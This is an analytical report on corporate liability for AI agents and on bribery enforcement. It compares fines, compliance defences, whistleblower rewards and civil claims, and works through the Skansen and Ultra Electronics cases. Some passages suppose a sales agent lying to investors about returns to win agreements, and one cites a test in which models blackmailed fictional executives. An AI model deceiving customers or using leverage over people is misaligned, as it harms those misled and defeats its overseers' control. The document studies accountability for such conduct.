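At the highest fine, the programme cuts the expected length of the misconduct by a third, but the company nearly triples its harmful activity, and total harm rises by about a fifth. At the middle fine, the discount reduces harm. At the lowest fine, the company does not adopt the programme.

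Admati and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-reporting. With the highest fine and a 50% discount for reporting, the company misbehaves for two periods and then reports itself in the third if nobody has caught it by then. Expected harm rises from 7.9 to 9.2, and a 90% discount raises it to 11.6. With lower fines, the discounts reduce harm slightly. When the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, reporting cannot shorten the misconduct, so a discount never reduces harm and may increase it.

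These examples use invented numbers, and Admati and colleagues conclude only that the overall effect is hard to predict. Their model also leaves out the money that authorities save when firms report themselves, a benefit that the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell had identified earlier. Admati and colleagues accept that these savings should count, but think they may be smaller than the extra harm.

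Arlen and Kraakman have a good reply, because they start with a fine high enough that, even after the reduction, the firm expects to pay for all the harm it causes. It therefore cannot gain by doing more harm than its activity is worth. The objection is much stronger against the American policy, under which a company that reports may pay no penalty. Admati and colleagues see inadequate penalties as the underlying problem and would rather raise fines than offer discounts.

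The two models also differ in why misconduct happens. Arlen and Kraakman's firm cannot fully control its agents, whereas Admati and colleagues' company chooses misconduct because it is profitable. A firm with an AI sales agent could fit either model. If the agent starts exaggerating without anyone wanting it to, a reduced penalty for finding and reporting the fault is unlikely to encourage more exaggeration. But if managers know that exaggeration raises sales and choose the agent's goals accordingly, the prospect of a cheap settlement makes that strategy more attractive.

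The compulsory programme does best in all three rows of the table, which suggests making some monitoring of AI agents a legal duty. Admati and colleagues point to American power stations, which must report certain emissions hourly or face penalties. An equivalent rule for AI agents might require a firm to keep complete logs and to report when the number of false statements passes a set threshold. Arlen and Kraakman also considered inspecting firms and penalising poor monitoring before any wrongdoing is discovered, and suggested this for firms that could not afford the fine after a disaster.

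### Why having a programme should not be enough

In *Battle for Our Souls* (2023), Arlen and the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser argue against going further than reducing the penalty and exempting any firm with a good compliance programme, as some lawyers would. They draw on psychology to argue that employees who think of themselves as honest may still break the law if their workplace helps them to excuse it. A firm that can keep the profits of misconduct has little reason to remove those excuses, and may even encourage them through targets and bonuses while running a respectable compliance programme.

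Arlen and Kraakman made an economic version of this argument earlier. If a firm avoids liability by doing its duty, it still profits from any wrongs its programme misses, and so do employees whose pay depends on its profits. A fine that the firm must pay even when it has done its duty gives it a reason, as strict liability does, to change the targets and bonuses that a court would find hard to assess.

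The same applies to the goals of AI agents. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated most when they could set a machine to pursue profit without saying how. Under a full exemption, a company might escape liability because it trained its managers in honesty, even if it also let them set its sales agent's goal to "maximise conversions".

Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the law could use civil liability for the amount that every firm pays and keep criminal penalties for firms that failed to monitor or report. This would address the objection, from supporters of exemption, that it is unfair to punish a company that did everything a court could ask, because that company would face only civil liability.

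### Paying whistleblowers

Authorities can encourage firms to report without reducing fines, by making it more likely that unreported wrongs will be discovered. Suppose that the firm in the main example has found a wrong that has only a one in five chance of coming to light. With the higher fine at £500,000, silence costs £100,000 on average and reporting costs £200,000, so the firm keeps quiet. If a reward for whistleblowers raised the chance to one in two, silence would cost £250,000 on average and the firm would report.

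The United States already pays people who report some kinds of wrongdoing, including insider trading and fraud against the government. In October 2026 the British government said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers. Hours later, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) gave company boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlement talks, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. The two measures work well together, since a board that fears a tip-off from its own staff has more reason to use that line.

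The rewards are still a plan, and a controversial one. Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* reports that lawyers expect it to influence the choice of the SFO's next director, whose full support it will need. The rewards' effect will depend largely on the details. For example, a reward based on the fine would be worth less to an employee if the firm could cut the fine sharply by reporting first.

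Whistleblowers can reveal only what they know, and the people most likely to notice that an AI agent is lying to customers are the engineers who maintain it and the reviewers who read its messages. A firm that wanted to avoid tip-offs could employ fewer reviewers and let fewer engineers see the logs. Under strict liability, rewarding whistleblowers might therefore make some firms monitor less. Mixed liability discourages this, because a firm that had cut its reviewers would pay the higher fine if the misconduct were discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint.

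## When no person had the guilty mind

In the investor example, no employee read the AI agent's messages, so nobody could have blown the whistle. The comparison of designs has so far assumed that statements like the agent's count as the company's wrongdoing. In criminal law they may not, and then the size of the fine and the strength of the company's defence make no difference.

### The investor messages in a criminal court

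To convict the company under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, the prosecutor must prove knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the company "made" the statements and asks what the company knew.

Actual knowledge is hard to show because nobody checked the messages before they went out. The example also includes no one who suspected the truth and chose not to look.

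To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that the company was aware of the risk and that taking it was unreasonable, and the Law Commission sees problems with proving both. The company knew that the system was sending messages, but not that it was making any particular claim. The managers may not have foreseen that it would start to lie, or may have thought this so unlikely that running the system seemed reasonable, depending on how it was trained and tested. If the prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, there is no crime, even though investors signed agreements because of the lies.

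Awareness is probably becoming easier to prove. The same paper calls it well known that AI systems invent facts, and it describes a test of 16 leading models in which some blackmailed fictional executives even after being told not to. A sales director in 2026 can hardly claim not to have known that an AI agent might say something untrue. Disputes will more often be about whether the risk was unreasonable, and a firm with good test results can use them to argue that it wasn't. But if a firm's tests found that 2% of messages were false and it launched the agent anyway, those results prove that it was aware of the risk.

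### What each design does with the case

The senior manager test does not apply because no senior manager committed an offence, and American *respondeat superior* does not apply because no other employee did either. Courts have occasionally been more generous to prosecutors, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a federal appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. This could help prosecutors if the product team knew the real returns and a complaints clerk had seen one of the false promises, but not if only the AI agent had both pieces of information.

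A failure-to-prevent offence needs a crime by an associated person, and an AI agent is not a person. Section 89 is not on the list of crimes that can trigger the failure-to-prevent-fraud offence, so prosecutors would probably have to prove fraud by false representation, which requires that someone was dishonest. Without that crime, the company never has to show that its procedures were reasonable, so a firm with no controls is in the same position as one with excellent controls.

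The American sentencing guidelines apply only after a conviction, so their reductions for monitoring and reporting have nothing to reduce.

| Design | Nobody read the messages | A junior reviewer knowingly approved them |
|---|---|---|
| Liability through senior managers | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Respondeat superior* | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Not guilty | Guilty unless its procedures were reasonable |
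| American sentencing guidelines | No conviction, so no fine | Guilty, with a lower fine if it monitored and reported |

The table assumes that no senior manager was reckless, and that the reviewer was dishonest and meant to benefit the firm.

In the first comparison of the four designs, a failure-to-prevent offence made doing nothing far more expensive than monitoring. If the offence does not cover the agent's statements, doing nothing costs £0, as it does under the senior manager test. The offence has the same weakness as that test when people at every level of the firm are ignorant, although it seemed to solve the problem of ignorance at the top.

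Offences without a mental element have no such gap. An online agent's sale of a lottery ticket to a 15-year-old would probably make the agent's owner guilty, as the shop assistant's sale did in *Harrow v Shah*. The Arlen and Kraakman schemes could also work, because a legislature could attach their fines to the false statement itself.

AI agents can also hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire freelancers, or "taskers", through online platforms. One site already exists for this purpose, and a February 2026 advertisement on it asked for someone to bring a Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. If a tasker unknowingly helps commit a crime, neither the tasker nor the agent has the mental element required for it.

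Suppose the investor agent pays a freelancer, a stranger to the company, for an hour's work phoning hesitant investors and reading them a script. The freelancer is performing services for the company and so may be an associated person. The company's criminal liability would then depend on whether the freelancer believes the script. If so, the company has committed no offence, but if the freelancer realises the figures are false and carries on for the fee, the company may be guilty of failing to prevent fraud.

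### Why a firm may be safer without reviewers

When a firm has a person review its agent's messages, it adds someone who can commit a crime. A reviewer who sees that a message is false, and approves it because the team is behind on its target, may be committing fraud. The firm can avoid this risk by letting the agent send its messages without review.

In an invented example, an agent causes investors £500,000 of losses a year. Reviewers would cost £100,000 and reduce the losses to £200,000. Half of the victims discover what happened and get compensation. Having reviewers also creates a one in twenty chance each year that a reviewer knowingly approves false messages, prosecutors prove it and the court fines the firm £2 million.

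| | No reviewers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewers | £0 | £100,000 |
| Compensation | £250,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected fine | £0 | £100,000 |
| **Firm's total cost** | **£250,000** | **£300,000** |
| Investors' losses plus cost of reviewers | £500,000 | £300,000 |

The reviewers make society £200,000 better off, but the firm saves £50,000 by removing them. Without the criminal risk, it would have kept them. A due-diligence defence makes keeping them the cheaper choice again only if the firm expects the defence to succeed more than half the time.

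American copyright law creates a similar incentive. A company that profits from somebody else's infringement can be liable for it if the company has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. *Operational Agency* points out that this rule may fail when an AI agent works too independently for anyone to supervise. A company could therefore reduce its liability by giving up control.

Few firms would remove reviewers for this reason alone. But reviewers cost money and slow the agent down, so a firm may want to remove them anyway, and criminal law gives its lawyers no reason to object.

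### Treating the agent's decisions as the company's

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would address this problem by counting a company's automated systems as part of the company. Some philosophers argue that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain, for example to a notebook that a forgetful person relies on. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies this idea to companies, so that a court would sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) makes a similar argument about acts. The law treats an employee's acts as the company's because the company controls the employee and benefits from the work, and Diamantis argues that both reasons apply to the company's algorithms.

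Suppose the product database listed an expected return of 4%, and the agent could read it but told investors 9% because that figure won more agreements. On Diamantis's approach, the company knew the true figure and gave a false one to persuade people to invest, so it could be guilty under section 89. Removing the reviewers would no longer protect it. Any spending that stopped the lies would reduce its liability, but an unread AI policy would not.

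This would effectively be strict liability, so it would also discourage firms from keeping logs. Another problem is that a company treated as knowing whatever its systems contain can know less by storing less. An agent with no access to the product database would have to guess about returns, and a wrong guess looks more like an honest mistake than a lie. But customers are safer with an agent that can look up the answer. Courts could avoid rewarding ignorance by treating a confident guess as reckless.

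Proving what the agent was "trying" to do would also be difficult. The Law Commission warns that a model's own explanation of its output is unreliable, so a prosecutor would have to rely on patterns in the agent's outputs, such as false figures that appeared only when an investor hesitated.

*Operational Agency* proposes a more cautious use of the same evidence. A court would look at the goal the agent pursued, how far it predicted the results of its actions, and what safety measures its designers built in. These would stand in for intent, foresight and the standard of care, but only as evidence about the people and companies behind the agent. The safety measures are the most useful of the three for encouraging oversight, because an expert can test whether the agent was able to send an investor an unapproved figure, whatever the company's written policy says. For a crime such as fraud, though,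 a court would still be inferring human dishonesty from the behaviour of software, and that inference would be wrong if the company's employees were honest but never checked the agent.

The same objection applies more strongly to Diamantis's proposal. A conviction under section 89 would label a company dishonest or reckless although nobody in it was, which is what the judges in *Tesco v Nattrass* wanted to avoid. A supporter could reply that the investors lost their money to a deliberate strategy that the company started and profited from. This is a good reason to make the company pay, but a weaker reason to call it a criminal.

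### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI systems, because they have none. They want courts to hold the people and organisations that use AI to objective standards instead. Depending on the area of law, a court could presume that these users intended the foreseeable results, ask whether they took reasonable care, or apply strict liability.

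Ayres and Balkin use defamation to show why mental elements matter less for AI systems. American law protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures because the fear of being sued would discourage them from speaking. An AI system has no such fear, and they think it resembles a badly designed product more than a careless journalist.

For the investor messages, a court would ask what a reasonable company would have expected an agent to do when told to raise investment, with no limits on what it could say. The company would gain nothing by not knowing. Sacking the reviewers helped it under the existing law, but under this test it would be evidence of carelessness.

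For about twenty years, English criminal law used an objective test under which a person could be reckless without noticing an obvious risk. The House of Lords abandoned that test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, not realising that the fire would spread, and caused about £1 million of damage. The court quashed their convictions and restored the rule that a defendant must have been aware of the risk.

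The reasons for that decision are much weaker for companies, because a bank can pay people to look for dangers that a child may be unable to foresee. The better argument against an objective test is that the public takes "fraud" to mean that somebody lied, and a careless company did something different. Parliament could deal with this by creating a separate offence with its own name and lower penalties.

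The choice of objective standard would still matter, because a reasonable-care standard has the same weaknesses as a due-diligence defence, and strict liability can still discourage monitoring.

### An offence triggered by the false statement alone

Parliament could also keep the failure-to-prevent design but remove the requirement that a human commit a crime. A company would commit an offence if an automated system acting for it made a materially false statement that led a customer to enter an agreement, unless the company proved that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The UK has no such general offence, but the pricing offence in *Tesco v Nattrass* had a similar structure. Tesco escaped liability by blaming its store manager, but a company could not blame its AI agent in that way.

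This repair restores the costs in the first comparison, so a firm saves money by monitoring if courts can recognise the monitoring. Reviewers become an asset because their work is evidence for the defence, and the firm has a reason to keep its logs.

The offence would be harsher on AI agents than on people. A salesperson who misreads a table and quotes the wrong return has not committed fraud, so the company is not liable for failing to prevent it. If an AI agent made the same mistake, the company would need a defence. Some firms might then keep human sales staff even if they mislead customers more often than an AI agent would. Applying the offence to all false statements, whether a person or an AI agent made them, would remove this difference but turn many ordinary mistakes into possible crimes. A narrower trigger, such as a repeated pattern of false statements, would fit the investor example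 well because its agent lied systematically, but it would miss a single large lie.

Krook suggests a different limit. He would make users of AI agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and create a separate offence, requiring intent, for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. False statements would surely qualify as a commonly known risk. A strategy nobody had seen before might not, which would give firms some reason to wait for others to discover the dangers first.

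### What the investors can claim

The investors may not need a criminal conviction to get their money back. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on civil liability, from July 2026, concludes that existing English law can handle most cases, though the statement is not binding and covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the panel as finding it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A company is more likely to be liable for a false statement if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, or publishes the output without adequate oversight. The careless act will often be a human decision about how to design, test or deploy the system. But an investor suing for deceit would still have to prove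 that the company intended the false statement or was reckless about it.

Another route in English law is the Misrepresentation Act 1967. An investor who made a contract with the company because of its false statement can claim damages without proving fraud. The company must pay unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. If nobody at the company read the statement, it will be hard to prove that anybody believed it. The investor still has to persuade the court that the agent's words were the company's.

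These rules treat employees and AI systems differently. If a salesperson negligently misleads an investor, the employer is vicariously liable even if it supervised the salesperson well. The Taskforce thinks that a company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, because only a legal person can commit the wrong that the company would answer for. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft statement, a company may be vicariously liable when its employee uses AI negligently and gives a consumer wrong information, but not when the AI system gives the consumer the same information directly.

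So a company that replaces its sales staff with an AI agent may exchange strict liability for liability based on fault. Suppose that three wrongs of £100,000 each happen despite good monitoring, and that half are detected. With human staff, the firm expects to pay £150,000. With an AI agent, it pays nothing if the court accepts that it took reasonable care and no contract or statute makes it liable. The investors then bear the loss because, as the Taskforce writes, without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

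The final statement narrows this gap a little. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the statement's new section on non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm its AI system causes, even if the organisation was not negligent. There is no general duty of this kind to people who buy investments.

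In defamation, review can sometimes count against a firm. The panel thinks a company is more likely to be responsible for a defamatory statement if somebody there checked the AI system's output before publication. But it also thinks a company is more likely to be responsible if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. A company whose agent writes to thousands of people would therefore gain little by dismissing its reviewers, while one that published AI output only occasionally might gain more.

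The investors' main difficulty is proving carelessness. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures a baby after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Even a very unlikely injury can be legally foreseeable, since anyone can see that a robot might hurt a child in the same room. But the makers are not negligent if they took every reasonable precaution. For the investor agent, the central issue is therefore the quality of testing and supervision, and the company holds most of the evidence about both. The investors would probably also need expensive experts.

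### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defence that the system did so autonomously. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill's sponsor had in mind cases in which AI systems had led children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell.

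The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Investors still have to prove every part of their claim, including dishonesty if they allege fraud. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, liability in a negligence case depends on whether the company's oversight or deployment of the system fell below a reasonable standard.

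The law therefore makes it harder for a company to benefit from its agent's independence, but it does not settle who pays when everybody was careful. It affects oversight in the same way as an ordinary duty of care. Negligence law judges foreseeability objectively, so a company that avoided reading its agent's messages cannot use its own surprise as a defense.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union has extended strict liability to software, but mostly for other kinds of harm. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defective product, and "product" now includes AI systems. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they will presume a defect if it refuses. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep logs they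 might otherwise delete.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the investors would get nothing under it. It is also aimed at manufacturers, so a bank that bought an AI agent would normally fall outside it, though a company that substantially modifies a system can count as its manufacturer.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to victims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Victims would still have had to prove a company's fault, but in some cases courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these questions remain with national courts.

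In Britain, strict product liability covers little AI unless the system is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a review of whether the 1987 Act should cover software and whether its definitions of "defect" and "damage" need updating. Any benefit to investors would depend on the definition of "damage", because the Act does not currently compensate people who have only lost money.

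### Compliance defences in Texas and Colorado

Some American states reward oversight in their AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI systems for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging crime or unlawfully discriminating. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation by testing the system, including by having people try to make it misbehave. An internal review can also support the defence if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

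The defence in the Texas law is one of the few rules that protect a firm because its own monitoring found a problem, which strict liability fails to do. But the law's prohibitions depend on intent. A company whose agent began lying to investors without anyone intending it would not have broken the law, so it would not need the defence. The defence therefore rewards monitoring only in cases where somebody intended the problem.

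Colorado passed a broader scheme in 2024. Its AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care, which they could show by running a recognised risk management programme. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the affirmative defences. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or insurance. They must also explain decisions that go against the person and keep records for three years.

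The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, May 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The investor messages would probably fall outside it, because it exempts decisions about advertising and marketing. It also exempts consumer chatbots if an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in important decisions. A company may therefore be able to qualify for this exemption by writing such a policy, whatever its customers or staff do with the chatbot.

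The law is more useful against discrimination. An agent that offered worse loan terms to one ethnic group could be covered, and the three years of records might reveal the pattern. In a suit under existing discrimination law, the court will divide liability between developer and deployer by fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Goodwin expects this to encourage both companies to test their systems, although the law no longer requires them to run a risk programme.

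The enforcement rules may weaken that incentive. A company has 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies it, so a company that has never examined its agent can wait for the notice before acting. The attorney general can skip the notice if the company knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. A company that found a violation through its own monitoring, and was still fixing it, could therefore lose the 60 days that a company with no monitoring would get.

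## What bribery enforcement shows

Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery took effect on 1 July 2011, so it has a longer record than later offences built on the same model. There is a person behind every bribe, so prosecutors in these cases did not face the problem of a missing guilty mind. They could ask whether the company's procedures had done anything to stop the bribe.

### Eighteen companies in fifteen years

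In March 2025 the Solicitor General told Parliament that the SFO had successfully prosecuted 12 organisations under section 7 of the Bribery Act, counting DPAs as successes. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles cases the police investigate, had charged organisations five times (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Bribery*, 2025). A DPA with Ultra Electronics in May 2026 brings the combined total to 18.

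| Outcome | SFO | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | Standard Bank (2015), Sarclad (2016), Rolls-Royce (2017), Guralp Systems (2019), Airbus and Airline Services (2020), Amec Foster Wheeler, Bluu Solutions and Tetris Projects (2021), Ultra Electronics (2026) | Entain (2023) |
| Guilty plea | Sweett Group (2016), Petrofac (2021), Glencore (2022) | WABGS, Tritec Systems and Electron Systems (2022) |
| Jury conviction | None | Skansen Interiors (2018) |

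The penalties vary widely. Glencore, a commodities trader that admitted paying bribes as well as failing to prevent them, had to pay £276 million. Tritec and Electron, which won electrical work through a corrupt Coca-Cola employee, were fined £70,000 each, according to WilmerHale's *Failure to prevent bribery* (2022).

Only Skansen has asked a jury to accept its procedures, but United Insurance Brokers may soon do so too. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleges that the company's intermediaries bribed officials in Ecuador to win reinsurance contracts worth $38 million, and a contested trial would be the first time a jury has heard one of the SFO's section 7 cases (Serious Fraud Office, *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*). The trial is due in June 2027 (Coyle, 2025, *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*).

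*Bribery Act 2010*, WilmerHale's ten-year review of the law, suggested that section 7 had been remarkably successful if a deferred prosecution agreement is a good outcome for companies and society. But the number of settlements mostly reflects how prosecutors work. Settlements average little more than one a year, so a company could reasonably conclude that the risk of prosecution was small.

### Skansen's laminated policy

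Skansen Interiors was an office refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, who worked in a single open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts worth a total of £6 million from the property firm DTZ. Skansen's managing director arranged to pay a DTZ project manager for help with the bids, and the project manager received £10,000 in two instalments. The invoices were for surveys and drawings that nobody had produced. When someone asked which budget the payments belonged to, senior managers told the accounts team to record them as overseas living expenses.

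A new chief executive joined in January 2014 and learned that a further £29,000 was due. He doubted the managing director's explanation, opened an investigation and introduced an anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow the policy but tried to make the payment a few days later. The company stopped it, dismissed him and the commercial director, and reported the matter to the police and the National Crime Agency. It then gave the police its documents, including confidential legal advice. About 20 months later the police invited the company itself for an interview, and it was charged under section 7.

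This account comes from *The jury is out on compliance* by CMS, a law firm that acted in the case. Skansen argued that a tiny local firm did not need elaborate controls. Staff knew that bribery was wrong, several people had to approve each invoice, and a laminated policy on honest dealing hung on the office walls. Skansen had also stopped the largest payment. The jury still convicted the company. Because it had been dormant since 2014 and had no assets, the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without a punishment. The managing director and the project manager, who had both pleaded guilty, received prison sentences of 12 and 20 months, according to CMS's *Individuals sentenced following the first contested corporate bribery prosecution* (2018).

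Juries do not give reasons, so the best guide to the verdict is the prosecution's case. The prosecutor criticised Skansen for ignoring the new Act, keeping few records of its compliance work, never checking whether staff had read its policies and making nobody responsible for preventing bribery. The prosecutor cited the 2014 policy as a better example, because the chief executive had emailed it to everyone and asked them to click a button to confirm their agreement.

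But the managing director had agreed to that policy too, and it did not stop him from trying to pay the bribe. The payment failed because a new chief executive had the authority to block it and was suspicious enough to look into it. The accounts team had raised a useful question earlier but had no formal way to take it past the managers involved. CMS notes that the prosecution did not rely heavily on this gap, although it was probably the most important one. An AI agent that checks invoices would have the same problem if its alerts went only to the managing director.

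The case also gave small firms a reason not to report. CMS points out that the authorities knew about the bribes only because Skansen had told them. The CPS considered a DPA unsuitable for a dormant company, and said a conviction would send a message to the industry about having adequate procedures. Small companies may also conclude that they could end up in court if they report a crime, while a large employer in the same position can negotiate.

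### Ultra Electronics and the wrong scale

Ultra Electronics made electronic systems for defence and aerospace. It had more than 4,000 staff and was in the FTSE 250 index of large British companies. In 2026 it accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery connected with three contracts, one in Oman and two in Algeria. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged no individuals, and the judge made no findings against any. The facts come from the SFO's *Statement of Facts*, which the company agreed to.

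The Omani contract was to supply computer systems to two airports and was worth £150 million to £200 million. While preparing the bid, employees discussed paying 800,000 rials, about £1.3 million, to a "third man" who could deliver a "knockout blow". Ultra's joint venture won the contract in 2011. The following year, it paid that amount into an individual's personal bank account under a consultancy agreement. Ultra and the SFO agreed that the payments were probably meant, at least in part, for an official.

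Some people raised doubts. In October 2011 the company secretary asked a divisional managing director how he knew that Ultra's Omani partner had dealt ethically with the government. "I don't!" he replied. In April 2012 the joint venture's new project director wrote that the consultant's invoice "does not sit comfortably with me", and suggested discussing it in person instead of by email. The payments went ahead over the next three months.

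In Algeria, a senior executive arranged large commissions for local agents and paid one of them about £37,000, apparently to cover bribes. In November 2016 the executive told this agent that the agent's company had failed the legal department's due diligence checks. That should have ended the relationship, but the executive instead proposed cutting the agent's fee from $4 million to $400,000. Ultra won neither Algerian contract.

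Ultra had written policies on agents, joint ventures and bids. It accepted that they were inadequate, for reasons that included the following:

- It had no formal process for assessing the risk of bribery.
- Staff were supposed to complete an approval form for every bid. Investigators found no final form for the Omani bid, and staff completed the form for the Algerian airport months after the bid went in. That form stated that there would be no agent, although Ultra had already carried out some checks on one.
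- Business units had to keep an up-to-date list of their agents, but Ultra did not monitor the lists properly.
- It gave some anti-bribery training, but its attendance records were incomplete.

The most instructive failure was that Ultra did not update its threshold for "high" risk countries, where agents faced more thorough checks. The policy set the threshold at a score of 4 or less on Transparency International's corruption index. Algeria scored 2.9 out of 10 in 2011. The next year the index switched to a scale of 0 to 100, and Algeria scored 34. Under the old threshold, Algeria became "low" risk, so agents there escaped the stricter checks.

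A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose it sends the agent's messages to a human reviewer whenever a filter scores the risk of a false statement above 0.8, and the filter's supplier then changes the scoring. The policy would still be in place, but the risky messages would stop reaching the reviewers. The company could catch this by planting a false message every month and checking whether a reviewer receives it. Clifford Chance's *Lessons for corporates from the SFO's latest deferred prosecution agreement* recommends testing or sampling to check that staff follow the company's approval steps, and reviewing policies when outside conditions change.

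### How the penalty came to £10 million

Ultra's own procedures did not uncover the Algerian payments. In 2017 an agent's business partner threatened to sue over unpaid fees and mentioned "dubious" payments while seeking a settlement. Algerian newspapers began reporting allegations in February 2018, and Ultra reported itself to the SFO the next month.

In July 2022, when talks about a DPA were almost complete, Ultra told the SFO about Oman and said that a 2015 internal inquiry had found no evidence of bribery there. The SFO disagreed after seeing the material, and withdrew from the talks that November. By then funds managed by the private equity firm Advent had bought the company. The new owners replaced the board and senior management, brought in a new compliance team and hired new lawyers, who investigated Oman again. The new owners also began to close Ultra's old joint ventures, greatly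 reduced its use of agents and required the board to approve any new agents. Mr Justice Hilliard (2026), in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*, approved the DPA on 1 May 2026, more than eight years after the first report.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain from the three contracts, as the SFO estimated it | £6.79 million |
| Multiplied by three because culpability was high | £20.37 million |
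| Less 45% for reporting and cooperating | £11.20 million |
| Less 10% because the offences overlapped | £10.08 million |

Ultra also paid £4.8 million towards the SFO's costs. If it had pleaded guilty and received the usual one-third reduction, the same calculation would have produced a fine of about £12.2 million, so the DPA reduced the penalty by only about £2.1 million. The DPA's main value was avoiding a conviction, although section 7 is not among the offences that automatically bar a company from British public contracts.

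The judge gave Ultra a 45% discount instead of the full 50% because it disclosed the Oman problem late, a difference of about £900,000. Ultra also had to restart its negotiations, but a company deciding whether to disclose a second problem might still consider the direct cost of waiting modest. In October 2026 the SFO tried to make reporting easier by letting companies discuss a case, possibly anonymously, before deciding whether to report it. WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) points out that a company that says nothing may still get a DPA if it cooperates extremely well once caught.

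The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption fears that defence companies will treat such a penalty as a cost of doing business (Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026)). The arithmetic supports this. A company that expected a gain of £6.79 million and a penalty of £10.08 million would expect to profit from bribery if it thought its chance of being caught was below about two-thirds. If it also expected to pay £4.8 million in costs, the threshold would be about 46%. Ultra actually lost £31.8 million on the Omani contract, which Oman's government ended in 2015, but nobody could have counted on that when agreeing the payments.

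The timing weakened the incentive further. The SFO found that the misconduct had not lowered the price the buyers paid for Ultra, so the shareholders who sold in 2022 apparently bore none of the penalty. Everyone suspected of involvement had already left. The judge gave great weight to Ultra now being "effectively a different entity", which is a fair reason to be lenient to its new owners. But a manager in 2011 deciding how carefully to check an agent had little to fear from a fine that somebody else would pay 15 years later. The DPA did more to influence the new owners, who have to report on their compliance programme every year for three years.

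### Convicting the people who pay bribes

The threat of personal punishment could make up for a weak corporate penalty, but individuals have rarely been punished. In the twelve years that DPAs have existed, the SFO has convicted only one individual after a company's admissions in a related DPA, according to Mondaq's *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*. Prosecutors have charged more people after companies pleaded guilty. Six former Glencore employees are due to stand trial in October 2027 over oil contracts in West and Central Africa. Petrofac pleaded guilty in 2021, and two of its former executives are now on trial in London, accused of paying $23 million in bribes to win contracts worth $3.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Former Petrofac executives in court for bribing UAE officials* (Prickett, 2026).

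Old bribery cases are hard to prove. In 2023 the SFO charged two former London Mining executives and a consultant with corruption in Sierra Leone between 2009 and 2014. It dropped the case in February 2026, blaming trial delays, difficulty obtaining and reviewing material, and problems with witness evidence (Serious Fraud Office's *London Mining Plc* (2024)). The collapse exposed faults in the SFO's older evidence-handling software, and the SFO began to review 20 other cases, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026).

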